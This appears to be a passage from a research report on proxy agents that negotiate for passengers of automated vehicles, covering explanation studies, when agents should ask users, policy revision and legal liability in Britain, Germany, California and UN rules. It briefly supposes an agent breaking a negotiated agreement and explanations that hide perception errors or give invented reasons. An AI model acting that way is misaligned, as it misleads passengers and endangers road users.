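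The timing of explanations also matters. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) describes an experiment in which a highly automated car met events such as a swerving vehicle or road construction ahead. Depending on the condition, the car explained its plan before reacting, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation or asked for permission. According to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted. Explaining first is easy when the vehicle changes its route, but at a merge the agents may agree only a moment before the vehicle moves. An agent that announces its plan before they agree may have to correct itself.

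*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites a study by Kim and colleagues on real roads, in which users preferred explanations in critical and risky situations to a constant stream of information. Jansen's crossing was puzzling but not dangerous. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) treats harmless but questionable driving as a separate case that can also need an explanation, either in advance or on request afterwards. A "why?" button would suit the crossing, because passengers who were not puzzled would not have to listen to an explanation.

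Wrong explanations do more damage than their content alone would suggest. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds. Each participant saw the same scenes, with identical driving, accompanied by correct and incorrect explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, it might say that it was braking for a pedestrian, braking for a cyclist, or merging right because of a cyclist.

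| Rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the vehicle (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the vehicle rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in the driving even though it had not changed. This reaction is reasonable if the wrong explanation comes from the driving system, because a vehicle that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misclassified the pedestrian. It is less reasonable if a separate assistant generates the explanation, as in most of the systems Hardin describes. Passengers usually can't tell which one they are hearing, so a poor assistant could make a good driving system seem bad.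 The participants in this study were watching the road and could notice the error, but a passenger reading a book might believe the explanation.

Vaguer explanations hide perception errors. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people three simulated rides of about four minutes. In one ride, the vehicle used vague terms such as "road user" and never stated the color of a traffic light. In the other two, it gave specific explanations, and these revealed a perception error in 1 of 22 explanations on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

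On a scale from 1 to 7, passengers rated their safety at 4.89 with the vague explanations, 4.93 with the mostly correct specific ones and 3.86 when half were wrong. Average anxiety was about 2.8 in the first two rides and 3.93 in the third. Vague explanations therefore kept passengers about as calm as mostly correct specific ones did. But a vehicle that misidentified half of what it detected would have given the same vague explanations, so they don't help passengers match their trust to the vehicle's accuracy.

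Designers could leave out details that make no difference to the maneuver, such as whether the vehicle has classified a van as a bus, and keep those that do, such as whether it has recognized a green light. This could spare passengers needless worry about minor mistakes without hiding the serious ones.

### Whether explanations improve understanding

Most of these studies asked people how they felt about an explanation. But people can feel they understand a system without being able to predict it, and a user who wants to revise a policy needs to predict what the vehicle will do next.

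*ACTER* (2024) tested counterfactual explanations of crashes in a simulated highway task. These explanations showed how different earlier actions could have prevented the crash. Participants preferred them to the alternatives but were no better at diagnosing and correcting the failures. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes a similar result with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive explanations of the app's rules said they understood it better, but they did not predict its advice more accurately and tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

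Other experiments had better results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites one by Warren and colleagues in which an app advised people on drinking and driving. Participants who saw counterfactual explanations predicted the app's decisions in new cases better than those who saw causal explanations or none. Explanations can teach people how a system works, but favorable ratings don't show that people have learned it. Researchers testing a proxy agent should show passengers a new crossing and ask them what their vehicle will do there.

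Ratings may be especially misleading for messages that mention a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people found explanations better and more trustworthy the more they seemed to mention the vehicle's goals, desires or intentions. Jansen's sample message about the user's preferred safety margin does this and would probably score well, and just as well if the vehicle had really slowed because a camera was dirty. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) treats faithful explanations, which give the system's real reasons, as essential.

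### Naming the cause of a maneuver

Jansen proposes that the agent attribute each maneuver to one of four causes. In his example of a crossing, each cause would lead to a different message and give the passenger a different way to respond.

| Cause | Message | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | "Slowed to keep the required 3 seconds from the pedestrian" | Report a mistake, but not lower the limit |
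| The user's policy | "Slowed early because you asked for 4 seconds near pedestrians" | Change the limit |
| A guess about another person | "Slowed because the cyclist seemed likely to go first" | Correct the guess |
| A compromise with another agent | "Gave way because the pedestrian's agent asked for a larger gap" | Change how readily the agent gives way |

The agent could find the cause of its choice by changing one factor at a time and recalculating. In the earlier crossing calculation, the 3-second rule stopped the vehicle from passing ahead of the pedestrian, and the patient passenger's low delay weight made it brake early rather than late. Both the hard constraint and the policy were therefore causes. The agent should name the rule if the passenger asks, "Why didn't we go first?", and the delay weight if the passenger asks, "Why did we brake so early?" A message that gives only one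 cause may not answer the question the passenger has in mind.

Recalculation fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the law requires 3 seconds, the user has asked for 4, and passing first would leave 1.5. Dropping one limit changes nothing, because the other still rules out the maneuver. The agent should then name the hard constraint, which here is the legal limit. If it named the user's limit, the user might lower it and find that the vehicle drives as before.

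Compromises are the hardest to attribute because the passenger's agent has information only about its own side. It can record what the pedestrian's agent requested, but not whether the pedestrian needed the larger gap or their agent was just bargaining. Asking for the reason could expose private information, such as a disability. If the delivery robot stops because of an internal policy, the passenger's agent may not have access to that reason. An honest message would then be "The robot stopped, reason unknown", although passengers will probably like this less than an invented reason.

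### When to ask and when to act

In the remaining decisions, the agent doesn't know what the user wants. Feng argues that preference, agreement and readiness are different and need different evidence. A preference is what someone wants, such as brisk merging. Agreement is a response to one request, such as tapping "OK" when the vehicle offers to merge ahead of a truck. Readiness is the ability to do what the situation requires, such as taking the wheel.

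An agent needs to distinguish a user's agreement to one action from their lasting preferences and their readiness to drive. Someone who taps "OK" to get back to a film has agreed to one merge, but may not prefer brisk merging and may not have looked at the traffic. The agent should therefore not change its driving policy because of that tap. It also cannot infer from a stored preference for fast driving that a fallback driver is ready to take over now. A passenger does not need to be ready to drive, but does need to have understood the question.

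Feng's test is that a question is worthwhile only if its expected contribution to the decision exceeds the attention and time it takes. She doesn't express this as a formula, but a simple version would be:

value of asking = chance of a timely answer × chance that the agent's guess is wrong × loss from a wrong guess − cost of asking

The formula assumes that a timely answer is correct. The illustrative examples below measure losses in seconds of the user's time, and every question takes 5 seconds of it.

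| Question | Timely answer | Wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side of a blocked drop-off? | 90% | 40% | 60 s | 21.6 − 5 = **16.6** |
| The same, once the agent knows the user's habits | 90% | 5% | 60 s | 2.7 − 5 = **−2.3** |
| Who should go first at this merge? | 10% | 50% | 4 s | 0.2 − 5 = **−4.8** |
| After the trip: who should go first at merges like that one? | 90% | 50% | 4 s at each of 100 merges | 180 − 5 = **175** |

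It is never worth asking the user about the merge while it is happening, but a question about all such merges is the most valuable in the table, because the user answers it only once and the answer comes in time for every later merge. At least for small conflicts that recur, this supports Jansen's shift from individual maneuvers to policies better than his argument about numbers of road users does.

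Together with Feng's point about planning for silence and unclear answers, the formula suggests the following rule:

1. **Only one maneuver is permitted.** The agent carries it out and doesn't ask.
2. **Several are permitted, but asking has no positive value.** The agent follows the policy and may ask about similar cases later.
3. **Asking has positive value and waiting is safe.** The agent asks once and holds a safe default, such as staying in its lane. If the answer is late or unclear, it keeps to the default.
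4. **No maneuver that continues the trip is permitted, or the default stops being safe.** The vehicle slows or stops in the safest place it can reach, then informs the user.

A user can ask for a stop at any of these points. The hard constraints still determine where the vehicle stops, because stopping in the middle of a crossing could be worse than driving another 20 meters. The interface should confirm the request at once and show where the vehicle will stop, or the user may think nothing has happened.

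An override that makes the vehicle more careful can take effect immediately, even if the agent has just agreed to go first, as long as braking would not endanger the vehicle behind. But the agent should refuse an override to go first once it has promised to yield, because someone may already be moving. Feng notes that sentences such as "I will yield" and "you can continue reading" commit the vehicle to particular actions. Rephrasing a message can change what it seems to promise, so safety-critical messages probably need fixed wording even if a language model writes the rest.

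The rule's weakness is that the agent estimates its own chance of being wrong. An overconfident agent would ask too rarely to discover its mistake. It could check its estimate by asking the user about a few randomly chosen maneuvers after the trip. If it had expected to be wrong 5% of the time and users disagreed with 30% of the maneuvers, it should ask more often.

### Staying in the background or showing summaries

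Jansen uses "minimal disclosure" for an agent that reports only important deviations, and "reflective transparency" for one that periodically shows summaries of its negotiations. Users may well disagree about which is better. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) describes a small design workshop that produced two interfaces for an automated car. One group of participants wanted an interface as sparse as a navigation display, with explicit messages only in emergencies. The other wanted to be able to see at any moment how the car understood the scene and chose its actions.

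Minimal disclosure interrupts people less, and the ratings in *When2Talk* suggest that many would welcome this. But it works worst for users whom the agent has misunderstood, because the agent can report a deviation only if it recognizes one. If it has wrongly inferred that its user likes to wait at merges, for example, every long wait matches its model and it reports nothing.

A summary could reveal the mistake. For example, it might show that the vehicle met 200 conflicts in a week and gave way in 150, and that the user's 4-second limit near pedestrians added six minutes of travel. No single message would show the total delay, because each delay lasts only a few seconds. The user could then accept the extra six minutes or lower the limit to 3 seconds.

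However, a summary comes too late to change any of the maneuvers in it, and users may stop opening it after the first week. A reasonable compromise would be to acknowledge serious events at once, hold other useful messages until a break in what the passenger is doing, and show a short summary when a pattern has noticeably delayed the user or reduced their comfort. This still needs to be tested over months, because one-hour sessions like those in *When2Talk* cannot show whether people keep reading the summaries.

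### Feeling in control

Users may understand everything the agent does and still feel that they have no control over it. Yekta and Schöning link higher levels of automation to less perceived control, more anxiety and a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action oneself. In one study they cite, automation beyond 90% strained the sense of agency even when designers had tried to support it. They suggest that better information can help, but add that the amount people want varies between people and changes with experience.

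Tanevska and colleagues asked 206 licensed drivers online to imagine two trips at the wheel of an automated car. In one, another car merged dangerously on a highway. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h on an apparently empty street, and then a school came into view. Only 14 participants added comments, but several of them wanted to be able to take over even though they trusted the car. One took control in the school scenario and complained that 20 km/h was too slow. Taking control made this person more comfortable but might have made children near the school less safe.

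People's trust in one trip correlated with their trust in the other (0.58), but the amount of automation they accepted in one trip did not correlate with the amount they accepted in the other (−0.002). The analysis is preliminary, and its participants imagined being drivers rather than passengers. Still, it is consistent with the finding in the survey by Zepf and colleagues that asking people how much control they want in general is a poor way to predict how much they want in a particular situation.

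A proxy agent could give users a different kind of control, in which they recognize their own policy in how the vehicle drives. It is not yet clear whether this feels like control. Woide's experiment with aborting an overtaking maneuver suggests that an option to intervene may help even if people rarely use it. But designers could also add a button or slider that comforts users without affecting how the vehicle drives. Tests should therefore measure how much the driving changes when people use the control, as well as how they feel about it.

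### Contesting a decision and revising the policy

After the crossing, the passenger can no longer change who went first. What the passenger can still contest depends on what went wrong:

- **The facts.** The vehicle braked for a pedestrian who was only waiting for a bus. The passenger can report the error, and the developer can check the recording.
- **The application of the policy.** The user asked for assertive driving in light traffic, and the agent treated three parked cars as heavy traffic. The user can correct the definition.
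- **The preference itself.** The agent learned from old overrides that the user is impatient. The user can delete this inference without having to override the vehicle again and again.
- **The bargain.** The agent gave way at five merges in a row. The user can set a limit on how often it does so.
- **The hard constraint.** The user thinks that 3 seconds is too cautious. The user can complain to whoever set the limit, but the agent must not change it.

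Users can make such objections only if the vehicle keeps a record. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* suggests storing the vehicle's actions and their explanations for analysis after the trip. For a proxy agent, the record would also have to include the maneuvers the agent considered, the policy in force at the time and any messages it exchanged with other agents. Feng wants changes in the agent's memory, its model of the user and its software to be traceable too, so that researchers can find out which change made matters worse. This would also help users see whether a difference in how the vehicle drives comes from a setting or an update.

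Such a record also shows where people went and how other road users behaved. The vehicle could keep detailed data for a short time and save an event for longer only if the user contests it or someone is hurt. A user who notices a pattern months later would then have only the summaries to consult.

Revising the policy should be easier than creating it. The interface could list the preferences a user has stated separately from those the agent has inferred, with the date of each and the situations it covers. Before storing a change, the agent could replay recent conflicts with the new setting and show, for example, that a 3-second limit would have let the vehicle go first at 2 of last week's 31 crossings. This is only an estimate, because the pedestrians might have behaved differently, but it would be more informative than the word "assertive" and would show when a change has no effect.

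An undo function would limit the damage from a poor edit. But an agent that returns to an old version of the policy should keep the corrections the user has made since. Feng argues that memory has to preserve important failures and corrections while the agent updates stale expectations. She proposes comparing agents with a long memory against agents that remember only recent trips or nothing. If the long memory doesn't lead to better decisions, users would be better off with a short policy they can read in full.

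## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

A user can correct a policy after a bad merge, but that does not help a cyclist injured in the merge. Someone has to pay for the injury, and someone may have committed an offense. Where lawmakers have written rules for automated driving, responsibility depends mainly on the user's legal role during the maneuver, and little on whether the user tapped a button for this merge or chose a profile last month.

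### Supervising drivers

At Levels 1 and 2 the user is the driver, and so is responsible for what a chosen profile does, as NHTSA pointed out when it asked Tesla about its Mad Max profile. Drivers may not realize this, though. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, warns that people can mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones.

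The manufacturer has its own duties, which is why NHTSA could force a recall over Tesla software that rolled through stop signs, even though each driver was responsible for stopping.

### Great Britain: the user-in-charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a role between driver and passenger called the "user-in-charge", who is in the vehicle and able to take control while an authorized feature drives. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), this person must be awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat, but does not have to watch the road.

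While the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offense through the way the vehicle drives. The Act lists four exceptions, and choosing a fast profile is not one of them. The immunity ends if the user fails to take over in the time allowed. It does not cover leaving the vehicle badly parked, failing to pay a toll, or a user who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works where it is not authorized.

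Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which will often be the manufacturer. Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offense, or would incur a penalty charge, with a person in control. The government can then fine the company, order it to change the vehicle's behavior or suspend the authorization. It can also order redress for road users who suffered loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. Careless and inconsiderate driving is an offense in Britain, so a profile that makes the vehicle force its way into gaps could cause an infraction without speeding.

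Some vehicles will have no user-in-charge, only passengers. These also need a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* describes the operator's tasks as non-driving ones, such as maintenance and dealing with breakdowns.

The interface could still matter because a vehicle counts as traveling autonomously only if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". If a design relied on the user to catch unsafe merges, the vehicle would fail this test and the user would remain a driver. An approval that only expresses a preference probably wouldn't have this effect, but the Act does not distinguish between the two cases.

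It also has no rule on driving profiles. The ten draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) would require vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably and be considerate around cyclists and pedestrians. Vehicles should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. Gentle braking fits these principles, but a fast profile that saved time by frightening cyclists would not, even if the vehicle were safer than human drivers on average.

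Personal policies are also difficult to authorize. The government can authorize a whole type of vehicle at once, but its assessment has to apply equally to every vehicle of that type. If each agent learns a different policy, the manufacturer would presumably have to show that the most assertive policy a user can reach is still safe. The Department for Transport has asked, but not yet answered, when a change in software or functionality should require a new authorization. A policy that changes every week makes that question harder.

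These parts of the Act are not yet in force. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. In its briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

### Germany: the technical supervisor

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 28, 2021, covers Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas. It replaces the driver with a technical supervisor, a qualified person who can switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers it proposes. Jansen cites the law as an example of the legal limits on an agent's model of its user.

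Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle has to put itself in a safe state and propose a maneuver, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The law therefore requires an approval interface, but the passenger has no part in it. The supervisor resembles the remote assistants at American robotaxi companies.

The keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the vehicle, must maintain it and provide the supervision. Under Germany's general traffic law, the keeper is also liable, up to a maximum sum, for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, even without proof of fault. A robotaxi passenger is not the vehicle's keeper, but the owner of a private automated vehicle usually is and would be liable whether the driving profile was fast or calm.

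German law has no specific rules on passengers' driving profiles. The vehicle must obey traffic rules by itself, including a general duty of consideration and a minimum distance of 1.5 meters when passing a cyclist in town. An approved vehicle could presumably offer comfort settings within those rules.

### California: notices to the manufacturer

Police in California who stopped an empty robotaxi used to have nobody to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has let them issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which is not a fine. The notice then goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permits.

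The passenger receives nothing, but an older definition in California's Vehicle Code leaves some doubt about private owners. It defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a robotaxi, this could mean the company that dispatches it. An owner who presses the start button from the back seat would also fit the definition.

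To deploy a vehicle, a manufacturer has to certify that the vehicle is designed to obey traffic law, with exceptions for safety, so users cannot expect to select a profile that speeds. Notices concern alleged violations, so a pushy but legal profile would not lead to a notice.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. For countries that approve vehicles under the UN's 1958 agreement, the regulation is still formally a draft. According to a July 30 notice (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027.

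Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the active system must perform all tactical and operational functions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A merge is therefore the system's decision, even if the user's preference influenced it. The regulation governs vehicle approval, however, and does not determine who compensates a victim.

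Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe an approach that relies less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and on-road monitoring. A manufacturer could try to justify a fast profile in its safety case, but it is unclear how the case should deal with thousands of personal policies. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in the summer, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

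### A merge that injures a cyclist

Suppose in 2028 a passenger in robotaxi A selects a fast profile. At a merge, the agents of A and car B agree that B will slow down and A will go first. While moving over, A passes 1 meter from a cyclist, who swerves, falls and breaks a wrist. Neither vehicle was speeding, and the cyclist had no agent.

In Britain, A's insurer has to compensate the cyclist if A caused the accident while driving itself, under a separate law of 2018. According to the Department for Transport, the insurer can then recover the money from others who were at fault. In Germany, the cyclist can claim from A's keeper and its insurer without proving fault. Neither route requires the cyclist to find out which agent made the mistake. That matters for what happens afterwards:

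| Who | Great Britain, once the Act is in force | Germany | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in A | Not the driver, so a driving offense is unlikely. A claim would have to show negligence. | Neither driver nor keeper. A claim would have to show fault. | Whether choosing a profile on offer can be negligent |
| A's manufacturer | Possible sanctions as the authorized entity, and a claim for a defective product | A claim for a defective product | Whether a profile that regulators accepted can be a defect |
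| A's operator | Has to show that it detected and responded to the problem | Pays as keeper. Its supervisor answers for his or her own mistakes. | Whether it should disable fast profiles where many people cycle |
| Provider of B's agent | A's insurer could claim if the provider's negligence contributed | A product claim, while B's keeper may be liable too | Whether a promise between agents creates a duty to a third person |

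The 1-meter gap counts against A under both regimes, but more strongly in Germany. In German towns, the 1.5-meter minimum is binding, so neither the passenger's profile nor a bargain between agents could lower it. In Britain, the Highway Code advises the same distance at speeds up to 30 mph. The regulator could still hold the gap against the manufacturer, because the draft safety principles refer to the Code as well as to traffic law.

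If the user had instead been a user-in-charge in a private car, the immunity from driving offenses should apply despite the fast profile. The outcome of a civil claim is less certain. Under the Act, the vehicle's behavior is also not treated as the user's if the user did not "in fact" bring it about, but courts have not yet considered whether someone who chose "fast" three weeks earlier in fact brought about a merge.

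Responsibility for A's own proxy agent is clearer, at least if it runs as part of the driving system. The Act defines a vehicle's equipment to include software and outside electronics that interact with equipment in the vehicle. An agent on a remote server could therefore count as part of A, and the authorized entity would be responsible for it even if another company supplied it. But a literal reading would also make B's agent part of A whenever the two exchange messages. Regulators would need to rule that out, or each manufacturer would be responsible for every agent its vehicles exchange messages with.

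Suppose B's agent then broke the agreement and B sped up, leaving A less room. A's insurer would have a better claim against B's side. But an agreement never allows a vehicle to ignore its sensors, so A should have been ready for B to break it, and the two sides would probably share the cost. In Germany, B's keeper can be liable even though B touched nobody, provided B's driving contributed to the accident. New EU rules treat software as a product if it reaches the market after December 9, 2026, which would make a claim against the agent's provider easier. In Britain, lawyers still dispute whether software sold by itself counts as a product.

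### Records that could show the cause

To divide the cost fairly, an investigator has to find out why A left only 1 meter. The method that an agent could use to explain itself, changing one factor and recalculating, also works here:

| Change one thing | If A would then have left 1.5 meters |
|---|---|
| Replace the fast profile with the standard one | The user's policy contributed, but the software also lacked a hard constraint |
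| Give the software the cyclist's true position | A perception fault contributed |
| Let B keep its promise | The broken bargain contributed |

More than one row can apply. To run these tests, the investigator needs the record a user would need to contest a decision, plus the sensor data and the software version, all with matching timestamps.

The recorders that regulators are planning would supply only some of this. The Department for Transport expects them to record when a vehicle starts and stops driving itself, when a person brakes or steers, when an emergency maneuver begins and ends, and when the vehicle detects a collision. After a serious event, the recorders would also keep sensor data, the vehicle's movements and the system's commands for steering and braking. The list does not include the user's profile or any messages between agents. If the cyclist fell without touching A, the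 vehicle might not detect a collision.

German law comes closer, because it requires keepers to store position data, the software's status and commands or information the vehicle received from outside in conflict scenarios, including near accidents. This should capture B's promise, though not necessarily the reason A's agent accepted it. People with a claim after an accident can request the relevant data from the keeper. In Britain, the manufacturer may hold the evidence against itself. The regulator can demand it, and the government is considering a duty to share data with insurers.

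Users may need the records as much as victims do. A person who claims the British immunity must prove they were the user-in-charge at the time. If the user took the wheel seconds before an accident, a timestamp may be the only evidence of who was driving.

These records reduce users' privacy. The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law before the British Act, recommended keeping the basic data, including some locations, for 39 months. This covers the three years in which an injured person can usually sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. A few entries per trip would reveal when and where someone travels, and decision records would reveal far more. At four traffic conflicts a minute, the rate in the earlier city example, a commuter who travels for an hour each working day would accumulate about 200,000 decision records in 39 months.

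Such a file could show that someone is often late, or began asking for gentle braking after a hospital visit. Insurers have told the Department for Transport that they would like vehicle data for pricing, and a habit of choosing "fast" would interest them. The Act makes it an offense to pass on regulatory data without permission, but the government can widen the permitted uses by regulation.

The records also include people outside the vehicle. A May 2026 proposal for a parallel UN regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. These images would probably show the cyclist and much of the negotiation, but not the profile the passenger chose that morning.

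To limit this drawback, the vehicle could record a policy only when it changes, number each version, and attach that number to the full record of a collision or near miss. An investigator would then know which policy was in force even after the vehicle had deleted the details of ordinary merges.

### More than a passenger, less than a driver

A taxi passenger who says "hurry up" is rarely to blame for a crash, but a proxy agent's user has more influence because the agent is less likely than a taxi driver to refuse. The user also benefits from the faster trip and, unlike a driver who makes a bad decision in half a second, has had time to think about the setting. If users are never held responsible for choosing an assertive policy, they have one more reason to choose it. In British law, a decision made before the driving starts can already be negligent. Under the 2018 law, an insurer need not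 compensate the person in charge for an accident due wholly to that person's negligence in letting the vehicle drive itself when this was not appropriate.

On the other side, a driver who sees the cyclist can slow down, while a passenger who set a policy last month may be reading. The passenger also does not control what "fast" means, and the manufacturer has told regulators that the setting is safe. Blaming the passenger would let the manufacturer sell a dangerous setting and leave customers responsible for the injuries it causes.

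The case for treating the user as a passenger is stronger when the manufacturer could have prevented what the vehicle did. A hard constraint of 1.5 meters would have protected the cyclist under every profile, so the passenger's preference should have little effect on who pays. A user who lied about an emergency to get priority or tampered with the agent should answer for more than a passenger would, because the manufacturer cannot easily check the story and may not know about the tampering.

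Manufacturers may try to shift responsibility by asking users to accept it before they can select "fast". In Britain, such an agreement would not remove the company's duties to the regulator or the insurer's duty to the cyclist. It would also be poor evidence that the user had understood the risk.
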